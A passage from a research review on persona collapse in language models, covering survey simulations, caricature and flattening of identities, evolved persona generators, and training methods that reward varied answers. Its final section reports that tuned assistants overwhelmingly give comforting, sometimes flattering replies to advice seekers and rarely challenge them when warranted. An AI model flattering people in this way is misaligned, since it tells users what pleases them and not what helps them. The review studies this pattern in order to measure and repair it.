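All eight models had already undergone alignment tuning, so none of this shows that it causes persona collapse. The researchers describe alignment as a plausible but unproven contributor. Giving base models the life stories that Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues used might allow a fair comparison on the same three measures.

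### Agents that all make the same choice

Collapse is easy to see when each persona makes a single choice. In *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, Özkan (2026) built character descriptions from 2,414 Turkish respondents to the World Values Survey. A Qwen model played 40 of these characters at a time, each in a separate session, and each character chose one option for a scenario. Özkan compared the pooled choices with a distribution that the same model wrote directly using Verbalized Sampling.

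Across four scenarios, each with five random samples of characters, the most popular option received 69% of the characters' choices, compared with 36% in the directly written distribution. Entropy fell from 1.46 to 0.77 in natural-log units, equivalent to a drop from about 4.3 equally popular options to 2.2. Özkan counted a run as collapsed if the top option's share was more than 15 percentage points higher with separate characters, and 85% of runs collapsed.

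The 85% figure compares two outputs of one model and includes no human answers to the same scenarios. Özkan also found that Verbalized Sampling makes distributions too broad, so some of the difference may come from the baseline. The figure shows that the two methods disagree, but a human baseline might give a lower rate.

In a larger set of 16 scenarios, concentration was highest where one answer was normatively correct (correlation 0.55). Social groups differed more when the choice involved a trade-off between values or budgets, with a total variation distance between groups of 0.37, compared with 0.11 where one answer was clearly right. People might also agree when an answer is clearly right, so high concentration is not always a mistake. Such agreement is harder to justify on matters of taste, where 92% of runs also collapsed. In a scenario about food preferences, 96% of the characters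 chose the same option.

When prompted with the characters' values but not their party preferences, the model gave the largest party 88.0% of the vote, compared with 42.6% in the actual election. Özkan attributes part of this gap to the survey, which lacks the questions about identity and candidates that separate supporters of rival parties with similar values.

Another possible cause is that the model turns a modest preference into a certainty. Suppose every voter has a 43% chance of supporting party A, 30% of supporting B and 27% of supporting C. The vote shares will be about right if each simulated voter's choice is drawn from these probabilities. But if each simulated voter names the most likely party, A wins every vote, even though the model estimated every voter's probabilities correctly.

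In an airline-booking task with a different model, GLM-5.2, 80% of the personas booked the cheapest flight. Only 7% of middle-income personas paid for comfort, compared with 32% of high-income personas. The persona affected the choice, but usually not enough to change it from the model's default.

### Estimating the distribution first

Özkan has the model write one distribution of answers for the whole population instead of asking each character separately. A program then gives each character an answer by combining the overall probability of an option with how well that option suits the character's profile, so that the totals match the distribution while groups can still differ. Each scenario needs only one call to the model, however many characters there are.

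Asking a model to write the distribution of answers, instead of answering as one persona at a time, brought survey results closer to those of real Turkish respondents in all three model families tested, reducing the total variation distance by 0.07 to 0.10. But the answers went from varying too little to varying too much, with the standard deviation rising from about half the human value to 1.26–1.37 times it. A correction that kept the average fixed reduced this ratio to 1.11 and improved the match further.

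Whether the model infers people's opinions is less clear. The distribution it wrote for the election was within 0.051 of the official result, but that result was probably in its training data. When Özkan changed a detail that should have shifted opinions, the average moved by 1.13 points on a ten-point scale. Changing a detail that should have made no difference moved it by 1.49 points. The method may therefore do well on familiar national totals and poorly on subgroups or new questions.

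Distribution-first simulation is a sensible choice for a poll with fixed options, and it fits Hu and colleagues' finding that tuned models describe disagreement better than they reproduce it. It is much less useful for generating forty different stories or complaints, because the program can only distribute options that already exist.

### Far apart between groups, close together within them

Personas converge on one answer in some studies and exaggerate their differences in others, and both can happen in one model. The model's default answer tends to dominate when a question has little to do with the persona's identity. But if the question is linked to a prominent trait, such as party or ideology, that trait can determine the answer almost completely.

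Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, compared simulated answers to American political surveys with human ones. They gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents. Across seven combinations of model and survey, the simulated gap between Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times the human gap, while the standard deviation within each party was 0.41 to 0.91 times the human figure. GPT-6.1-Sol differed most from people on both measures.

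For a rough estimate of how these distortions combine, suppose party explains 10% of the variance in people's answers. Variance grows with the square of distance, so GPT-6.1-Sol's wider party gap multiplies the variance between parties by 2.23², and its narrower spread multiplies the variance within parties by 0.41².

| | Between parties | Within parties | Total variance | Explained by party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
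| People | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 10% |
| Simulated people | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 77% |

The simulated population varies less overall than the real one, but its members' answers make their party much easier to guess. The calculation comes close to the measured result, in which party explained 7.6 times as much variance for GPT-6.1-Sol as for people, while the other combinations ranged from 2.5 to 4.3 times. An experimenter who compared only the average Democrat with the average Republican could easily conclude that the personas had produced plenty of variety.

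The models' answers on unrelated issues were also too strongly correlated. Correlations across domains, such as between climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strong as among people. Real voters often combine opinions associated with different parties. GPT-6.1-Sol had to answer all of a persona's questions in one call, which may have made its answers more consistent, but the open models answered each question separately and showed the same pattern.

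More randomness weakens these correlations but does not make the personas behave like real individuals. Bang and colleagues tried higher temperatures, instructions to avoid following a party line, and added backstories. With these changes, personas on the Qwen model switched to the other side of an issue in 14.9% to 18.1% of repeated answers, compared with 8.1% for real respondents who answered the same questions ten days apart. People within a party differ mostly in stable ways, which random switching reproduces poorly.

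The same distortion appears with other groups and countries. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models demographic profiles from an American survey and from a survey of 63 countries. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figure was 1.5% for people and about 67% for the model where it was highest.

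Those are the most extreme examples. For the typical American question, a demographic trait explained between 3 and 10 percentage points more of the variation in the models' answers than in people's. Still, the models erred in the same direction for nearly every combination of question and group, and more capable models did no better.

Exaggerating the differences between groups can lead to bad decisions. Chen and colleagues simulated a team trying to find the group with the strongest opinion on a subject. The models inflated the gaps between groups by a factor of two to four and identified the wrong group in 50% to 72% of cases.

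Bhattacharyya and colleagues found further evidence that models misplace the differences between groups. They compared how much pairs of demographic groups disagree in real data with how much they disagree when a model plays them. The correlations were weak or negative in tests of political opinion, moral choices and taste in websites. For GPT-4o's ratings of websites, the correlation was −0.37, so pairs that disagreed more in reality tended to disagree less in the simulation.

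### Caricature and flattening

Researchers had described persona outputs as caricatures before these surveys measured the problem. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) define a caricature as an answer that is distinguishable from what the model writes for an unspecified "person" and that exaggerates what is characteristic of the persona at the expense of the topic.

They measure the exaggeration by comparing each answer with two reference texts, one written on the topic without a persona and the other written as the persona without a topic. An answer scores near 0 if it resembles the first and near 1 if it resembles the second. When GPT-4 wrote about computers and electronics as a nonbinary person, for example, its answers were mostly about identity and activism. A classifier could easily recognise this persona, but mainly because the answers were off topic.

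The definition explains why tests that reward recognisable personas can be misleading. If every nonbinary persona writes about activism, the group differs greatly from others but has almost no variety within it. Suchecki and Florès found the same imbalance in European survey data.

The most direct evidence about variety within groups comes from free-text answers. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, recruited 3,200 people and covered 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. The questions included what it is like to belong to the group in America and the person's views on subjects such as immigration. For each question and identity, they compared 100 human answers with 100 from each of four models.

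For every identity, nearly every model gave less varied answers than people did on almost all of the four measures. When the team sorted the answers into five categories, those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically fell into only three. Models prompted to answer as nonbinary people often described how hard it is to have their pronouns ignored. Human participants gave more complicated accounts. For example, one identified as transmasculine and used both "he" and "they".

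Wang and colleagues also asked people to answer as members of groups they didn't belong to. For several identities, the models sounded more like these outsiders than like members of the group. Asked about immigration policy as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border. On the question about life in America, the visually impaired persona was significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to group members' answers in 18 of 24 comparisons across models and measures.

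The team suggests that models answer like outsiders because online text rarely states who wrote it, so phrases such as "a blind person" often come from passages that other people have written about the group. This explanation is convincing and has some support, since names associated with Black Americans often led to more authentic answers than the label "Black man" or "Black woman" did.

Their explanation for flattening is less convincing. They argue that training a model to predict text rewards the most likely answer and so erases minority views. But the usual training loss, cross-entropy, is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real proportions. If 70% of a group's texts express one opinion and 30% another, the ideal model would give them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Something else must contribute to the flattening, such as the missing information about authors or later tuning.

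One of the four models, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, was tuned on examples from which its developers had removed refusals and moralising. Its answers were also flat, so refusals and moralising in the tuning data can't be the only cause. But the model was still trained on assistant-style answers, so instruction tuning may be a cause. The experiments date from mid-2023, but the newer survey studies suggest that later models probably still have the problem.

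Demographic labels also did poorly when the only aim was to get many different answers. For three brainstorming and user-testing questions, random personas with details such as a cat named George and a favourite meal usually produced the most distinct answers, though some of this variety came from the model repeating the details. Still, someone who only wants a wider range of ideas has little reason to use race or gender labels and accept the stereotypes that come with them.

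### The right spread for the wrong people

Giving a model much more information about each person helps only a little. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built personas, or "twins", from real people's answers to more than 500 questions. They then asked both the people and their twins new questions with 164 outcomes. The correlation between a twin's answers and its human's averaged 0.20, compared with 0.15 for personas with only demographic details. The average error was practically the same for the two kinds of persona.

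The twins' answers also varied too little. Ahn and colleagues reanalysed most of these data and found that the typical standard deviation was 0.63 times the human one. In two other datasets, the ratios were 0.58 and 0.49. The exception was a set of political questions from 2016, where the ratio was 0.99. Exaggerated differences between the parties may have offset too little variation within them. Those answers also came from GPT-3, an older model without assistant tuning, so the higher ratio could equally mean that later models have lost variety.

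A model's answers can vary as much as people's without matching the individuals it is meant to simulate. When researchers trained GPT-4.1 on the panel's earlier answers, its spread rose from 63% to 93% of the human level, but its predictions captured less of what distinguished one person's answer to a particular question from another's. This person-specific match accounted for 4.3% of the variance before training and 1.7% after.

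Which persona gives which answer matters a great deal to someone who wants to know who holds an opinion, or which opinions the same person is likely to hold. It may not matter to someone who needs only a poll's overall percentages, because shuffling a question's answers among the personas would leave them unchanged.

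## Which changes to personas or training increase variety?

Most attempts to restore variety start with the personas, because anyone who can send a prompt can change them, while changing a model's training requires access to its weights and a lot of computing power. Researchers look for personas whose answers will differ widely, instead of drawing descriptions at random from a library.

### Evolving a program that writes personas

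Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind optimised their Persona Generator, a program that takes a short description of a situation and writes a population of personas for it. They searched for the version of the program whose personas would give the widest spread of answers.

One of their scenarios is a survey of elderly residents of a Japanese village in 2010. Gemini 2.5 Pro first turned a brief description into a questionnaire with three axes: community cohesion, adoption of technology and adherence to tradition. Each axis has several statements to rate on a five-point scale.

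The generator then works in two stages. First, a model goes through the population one person at a time and roughly places each person on the axes, taking account of those it has already placed. Then it expands each outline into a full description. It can expand all the outlines in parallel because the first stage has already settled how the people differ.

Each simulated villager then fills in the questionnaire. For every statement, Gemma 3 27B works out the kind of situation, the kind of person the villager is, and what such a person would do. The program clears the villager's memory after each statement so that one answer can't influence the next. The average answer on each axis gives the villager's position in a three-dimensional space.

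The team scored the resulting cloud of points with six measures. To measure coverage, they scattered 10,000 random points over the space of possible scores and calculated the share within a set distance of at least one persona. They chose the distance so that an ideal, evenly spread population of the same size would cover 99% of the space. The other measures include the volume the cloud encloses and the size of the largest empty region. Using several measures makes it harder for a poorly spread population to score well, since a few extreme personas can enclose a large volume and leave the middle empty.

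Finally, a system called AlphaEvolve improved the generator's code. Gemini generated changes to the code, such as requesting people at both ends of each axis or replacing childhood memories with three core beliefs. Each new program generated 25 personas per questionnaire, and the best-scoring programs became the starting point for further changes. The search took 500 rounds, about three days and 25 million calls to Gemma. The finished program takes little compute to run on a new scenario.

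On ten scenarios that the search had not used, the best program covered 82% of the space. Personas drawn at random from the American Nemotron data covered 73%, and prompts that gave only a name covered 44%.

The team compared 100 personas from each method with 1,000 real respondents to a Big Five personality questionnaire, because a wide spread of answers on an invented questionnaire doesn't prove that they resemble people's. In the table, coverage is the share of the human distribution that the personas reach, and a lower KL divergence means a closer match to the human proportions.

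| Source of the personas | Coverage of human answers | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved Persona Generator | 62.9% | 0.99 |
| Generator rewritten by Claude Opus 4.6 for diversity | 54.1% | 2.16 |
| Nemotron-Personas | 51.5% | 3.00 |
| Invented memories from childhood onwards | 44.0% | 3.73 |
| Names only | 28.1% | 5.03 |

Almost all of the evolved personas (98%) fell within the range of human answers, so the gain did not come from absurd characters. All these figures come from the tuned version of Gemma, so a tuned model can reach well over half of the human range if the descriptions are good enough. There was no base model for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the missing 37% is due to tuning.

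Part of the advantage comes from telling the model where each person stands on the traits being measured. One published persona is Elias, a former electrician facing artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2035. His description puts his "AGI Threat Appraisal" at 0.91, which is one of the two axes on which the questionnaire scores him. When a statement asks whether AGI threatens his future, the model can answer almost entirely from that number. The Nemotron personas contain no such hints. Claude's version of the generator did receive the axes, so it is the fairer baseline, and the evolved program beats it by 8.8 percentage points.

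On the ten test scenarios, the average distance between Nemotron personas was 2.56 in samples of 25 but only 0.90 in samples of 100. Random samples from one library should have about the same average distance at any size, so at least one of these numbers is probably wrong.

Tasks without a questionnaire are a better test because the model can't just read off a score. The team had the personas tell jokes and deal with the aftermath of a car crash. With the other methods, drivers stayed polite even after a distracted motorist had badly damaged their car, and the jokes kept reusing skeletons, atoms and a snail in a car dealership. In one exchange between evolved personas, an elderly stickler for traffic rules threatened to sue, and the other driver made fun of his stamp collecting. The evolved personas' outputs were also more varied on average when measured with embeddings, though the team considers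 this measure noisy. Neither task had human answers for comparison.

The evolved program also works with other models. Replacing Gemma with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Qwen 3.5 27B gave coverage of 75% and 81% on the test scenarios, close to the original 82%. The personas were further apart on average (3.14 and 3.30, up from 2.73) but filled the space a little less evenly.

### Choosing personas that stand far apart

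A Persona Generator needs axes, and nobody knows which axes matter for a request such as a metaphor about time. Moon and colleagues compared the embeddings of whole persona descriptions instead of using axes. They formed sets of five in several ways from 997 descriptions derived from Persona Hub, and used the same sets for every task.

To represent the pool, they looked for the five personas that would bring 90% of it within the smallest possible distance of at least one of them. To spread a set out, they maximised the distance between its two closest members:

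D(S) = min d(p, q), over all pairs of different personas p and q in S

A set with one close pair scores badly on this measure, however distant the other three personas are.

The team also wrote new personas with the same two aims. To fill the space evenly, they divided it into 1,024 cells and had a model keep writing personas, which raised the share of occupied cells from 62.3% to 96.5%. To find more unusual personas, they used an evolutionary search. A model receives a persona, its distance from its nearest neighbour and a score for how crowded its region is, then suggests ways to make the person less ordinary. The model rewrites the description accordingly, and the program keeps the new version if it is more isolated than its parent or among the more isolated in the pool.

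One persona from this search is a retired Latvian lieutenant colonel who arranges flowers competitively, plans his flower beds on topographic charts and secretly enjoys soap operas. The team then repeated its selection, picking the five personas farthest apart in the enlarged pool.

They tested the sets on the Alternate Uses Task, asking a tuned Gemma 4 model for 25 uses for each of seven everyday objects. "Spread" in the table is the extent of the region the answers occupy in embedding space, and originality is their average distance from common uses. People sorted the answers into kinds of use, and categories per use is the number of kinds divided by the number of valid answers. A model judge rated usefulness from 1 to 5, and its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.60 with people's.

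| Condition | Spread | Originality | Categories per use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 1.42 | 10.79 | 0.29 | 4.30 |
| Random personas | 1.54 | 11.89 | 0.33 | 4.28 |
| Farthest apart in the pool | 1.96 | 12.00 | 0.36 | 4.23 |
| Evolved personas | 2.53 | 13.61 | 0.43 | 4.08 |
| Personas written for the task | 3.46 | 15.46 | 0.56 | 3.59 |
| Creativity prompt, no persona | 5.15 | 17.15 | 0.50 | 3.38 |
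| Creativity prompt, evolved personas | 6.11 | 17.65 | 0.58 | 3.38 |

Random personas added little spread, and their interval overlaps the one for no persona. The evolved personas raised spread by 79% but lowered usefulness by about 5%. The size of the gain depends on the measure, though. The average cosine distance between two uses rose by only about 14%, from 0.188 to 0.214. The number of kinds of use per object, perhaps the easiest figure to interpret, rose from about seven to about eleven.

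A prompt without a persona produced even more original uses, but they were 21% less useful. The model writes five lists in a row and gets a more disappointed message before each new one, starting with "Really? Is this the best you can do?" The prompt also includes hints, such as looking for things with a similar shape to the object. Adding the evolved personas to this prompt increased the spread further without making the uses any less useful.

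The link between distant personas and varied answers is weaker than the table may suggest. Across 14 ways of choosing personas, the correlation between the distance among personas in a set and the average distance between their answers was 0.40, with a 90% interval from −0.19 to 0.78. On open questions from Infinity-Chat it was 0.55, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.81. Distance probably helps, because more distant personas gave more varied answers in every comparison that changed only the selection rule, but it doesn't explain most of the differences in variety.

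For the task-specific personas, the team asked a model for five people with different viewpoints on everyday objects, along with the needs and materials each should think about. The descriptions were much alike, with a cosine distance of only 0.130 between the closest pair, compared with 0.248 for random personas and 0.393 for the evolved ones. Yet the uses these personas suggested fell into more categories than those from the evolved personas, though they were less practical. Variety may depend more on what a persona leads the model to notice about an object than on how unusual the person is.

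Embedding distance can be a poor measure of how varied ideas are. The team also had uses that people suggested for the book, the fork and the tin can. These fell into far more categories per use (0.74) than those from the evolved personas (0.41). But the average cosine distance between human uses was 0.149, lower than in any of the model's conditions.

The second comparison used personas whose content words had been replaced with invented ones. These gibberish personas produced the highest average cosine distance of any condition, 0.233, even after the team deleted the invented words from the answers. About 31% of those answers were invalid.

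On the open questions, random personas lowered the average similarity of answers from 0.946 to 0.864, and evolved personas lowered it to 0.798. The team's figures imply that switching from random to evolved personas raised the average distance between answers from different personas from about 0.15 to 0.23, but raised the distance between answers from the same persona only from about 0.08 to 0.10. Most of the extra variety was therefore between personas.

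This lowered quality from 4.84 to 4.43 and then to 3.48 out of 5. The judge's scores agree poorly with people's, but a drop of that size is hard to dismiss. The team also picked the five test questions by hand from the hundred in the set.

Personas hardly changed scores on the Divergent Association Task, a word-association test in which the model lists ten nouns as unrelated to one another as possible and is scored on their average distance in meaning. The model scored 89.13 without a persona, 89.15 with random personas and 89.48 with evolved ones, all within the margin of error. People average 78.19, and the model without a persona already outscored about 96% of them, so there was little room for improvement. Personas have less to add when the task itself already calls for varied answers.

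### Different personas or more personas

These gains seem to conflict with the finding in *The Chameleon's Limit* that adding personas doesn't close the gap with people. *More Is Not More* (2026) reports a similar result for opinions. In all seven models tested, giving the model a persona made opinions considerably more varied, but increasing the number of personas from 5 to 20 added only a small or negligible amount of variety within the simulated group.

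Adding more personas is a separate change from choosing different ones, however. If 90% of the personas in a library lead the model to call time a river and 10% lead it to call time a thief, two answers from randomly drawn personas differ 18% of the time, whether the set has five personas or twenty. A larger set does make it more likely that at least one answer mentions a thief, so the expected number of different images rises from 1.41 with five personas to 1.88 with twenty. Deliberately picking one persona of each kind produces both images with only two personas.

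This also explains why adding personas can appear to help on one measure but not on another. *More Is Not More* found that adding personas widened the range of opinions more than adding detail to existing ones did, even though the average variety barely changed. The largest gain came from going from no persona to a simple one. In three models, adding demographic attributes to an occupation made the opinions more similar.

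The benchmarks also differ. Paglieri and colleagues average each persona's answers into a few scores, usually two or three and at most five, and a small population can cover so few dimensions. *The Chameleon's Limit* compares 44 separate answters with those of real respondents. A population might therefore include every level of extraversion while its personas combine answers in ways that no human does. Moon and colleagues' tests of uses and open questions reward any valid difference, whether or not a person would have come up with it.

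Selecting personas from a library can't increase variety if they all lead the model to the same answer. An evolutionary search can try more unusual personas, but if those don't help either, the remaining option is to change the model.

### Training that rewards variety

Ordinary reinforcement learning does not reward a model for varying its good answers. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) writes the usual objective as the average reward r(x, y) over answers that the model draws independently, so fifty copies of one excellent metaphor score as well as fifty different metaphors of the same quality. The paper proposes reinforcement learning that conditions the model on a mode and aims to produce answers that are good, diverse and not redundant.

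A simpler remedy, *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), changes which answers the model learns to prefer. It builds training pairs from a pool of answers to the same request, with rare but good answers as the preferred ones and common but poor answers as the rejected ones. It then trains the model in much the same way as DPO.

In one of the tests, the model had to generate a random persona with three characteristics. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o kept describing similar people, and ordinary DPO reduced variety further. The new method produced more unique attributes and relied less on the most common ones. Sampling new answers during training gave up to 9.14% more diversity than using a fixed collection. This could help someone build a persona library, but a model that generates more varied personas may still give similar answers when it plays them.

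Other methods reward variety more directly. DARLING, a 2025 reinforcement-learning method, combines a quality score with a measure of how much an answer differs in meaning from other answers to the same request. Spectrum Tuning, also from 2025, trains a model on examples from many distributions, including those of people's preferences, so that it learns to follow whichever distribution the prompt implies. This is more similar to persona prompting, because the model learns to depart from its default when the context calls for it.

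How training for variety affects personas depends on which differences it rewards. The invented nurse chooses a drip, a river or an opponent with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the chess player has the same probabilities in reverse order. If training rewarded variety within each persona separately, and flattened each distribution by taking square roots and rescaling, the nurse's probabilities would become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Each persona would be more varied, but the distance between the two would fall from 0.5 to 0.28.

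If the reward instead penalises images that both personas use, both mention the river less often and their answers differ more. Developers who want distinct personas therefore need to compare answers across personas during training. A general reward for variety might make each persona less predictable and the personas harder to tell apart.

Very few training methods have results with persona prompts. One comes from Peng, Li and colleagues at Tencent (2026). In *Semantic Flow Regularization*, they studied models fine-tuned to reply in particular personas or tones and found that the replies were very similar across styles. They blame the standard training loss, which scores one token at a time and tends to suppress diverse continuations when styles share the same internal representations.

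One training method gives the model a second task, which is to use its hidden states to predict the meaning of the text still to come, in the form of sentence embeddings. The model makes these predictions with flow matching, a technique that gradually turns random noise into a sample from a target distribution. Because different noise leads to different samples, the model can represent several plausible continuations instead of one average. The extra component is needed only in training, so the finished model takes no extra compute to run.

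In tests on Qwen3-32B with nine personas from a large commercial dialogue dataset, the method improved diversity, fidelity to the style and quality compared with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Nine house styles are far fewer than the personas in a million-person library, but the experiment does train and test the model on answering as different personas. Oh and colleagues similarly attached random personas to maths problems during reinforcement learning, although they measured consistency of role-play, not variety.

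### Repairing collapse in advice

A model can also lose variety in how it approaches different people. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) use "persona" to mean the stance of a single reply, not a persona prompt. The model receives only a description of someone's situation and has to find a suitable stance itself. The researchers compare many ways of restoring lost variety and ask people whether they like the results.

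The team scored each reply on whether it soothes or challenges, and on whether it respects the person's own judgement and the facts. This gives five stances. A Healer comforts and a Stoic challenges, both constructively. An Enabler comforts without regard for reality or the person's agency, and a Doomer is harsh without offering a way forward. A Technician gives neutral, practical help.

Across 1,280 situations from Reddit, 46.2% of highly rated human replies took the Healer stance, compared with 91.3% to 99.8% of replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The effective number of stances was 3.87 for people and at most 1.45 for the models.

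Much of this shift appeared during instruction tuning. In the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the share of Healers rose from 26.9% in the base model to 70.2% after instruction tuning and 78.2% after DPO, before falling to 74.0% in the final assistant. Labels from all three model judges showed more Healers after tuning, but only one judge's labels showed a decline in the overall variety of stances.

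Training the assistant to imitate human replies raised the effective number of stances from 2.33 to between 4.08 and 4.40, compared with 4.08 for people on the same test. But the advice got worse. Where a person had challenged someone constructively, the imitation models gave Doomer replies 57% to 68% of the time. In a blinded study, 178 people experienced in giving advice rated the imitation models above the original assistant only about a quarter of the time, both for what the advice seeker would want now and for what would help in the long run.

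Upvoted Reddit replies are questionable examples of good advice, since voters sometimes reward cruelty or a good joke. Raters may also have objected to the tone, wording or format. Still, this repair would have looked like a complete success if the test had measured only variety.

With more guidance, the assistant could sometimes take the stances it had been missing. When a situation called for a challenge, only 7.9% of sets of six replies included a constructive one. Telling the assistant which stance the human had taken, or giving it a reconstructed reason for that stance, roughly tripled that share.

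The team also trained a simple classifier on the model's hidden states just before it began to reply. The classifier identified the right kind of stance 65.4% of the time, while the replies matched it 30.8% of the time, so information about the right stance was available but the model didn't act on it. A classifier that used only the input embeddings reached 59.9%, so fairly simple cues in the wording explain a good part of the first classifier's accuracy.

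Kumar and colleagues therefore tried to teach the choice of stance without copying the human wording. They compared 13 training recipes. In the best one, the original assistant wrote six replies to each situation, three of them with guidance reconstructed from the human answer. The team fine-tuned the assistant on the reply whose stance was closest to the human's, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only the quality of the advice. The finished model takes only the situation as input.

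The model matched the constructive version of the human stance 32.6% of the time after the first step and 40.7% after the second. It challenged people in 51.0% of the cases where a judge thought a challenge was warranted and in 6.4% of the cases where it was not. The imitation models challenged people slightly more often when it was warranted, but about twice as often when it wasn't.

Changing the hidden states directly was less effective. Shifting the original assistant's hidden states away from flattery raised its rate of warranted challenges only from 16% to 20%. Shifting them along a direction derived from the trained models' constructive challenges raised that rate to 39%, but unwarranted challenges also rose from 1% to 5%.

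In a second study, 159 raters preferred the best model to the original assistant 56.3% of the time when they considered long-term help, but 49.5% of the time when they considered what the advice seeker would want now. Preference data collected right after a reply would therefore have given developers little reason to choose the more varied model. Raters also judged its advice slightly more harmful, by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale, although the model judges used in development had predicted less harm.
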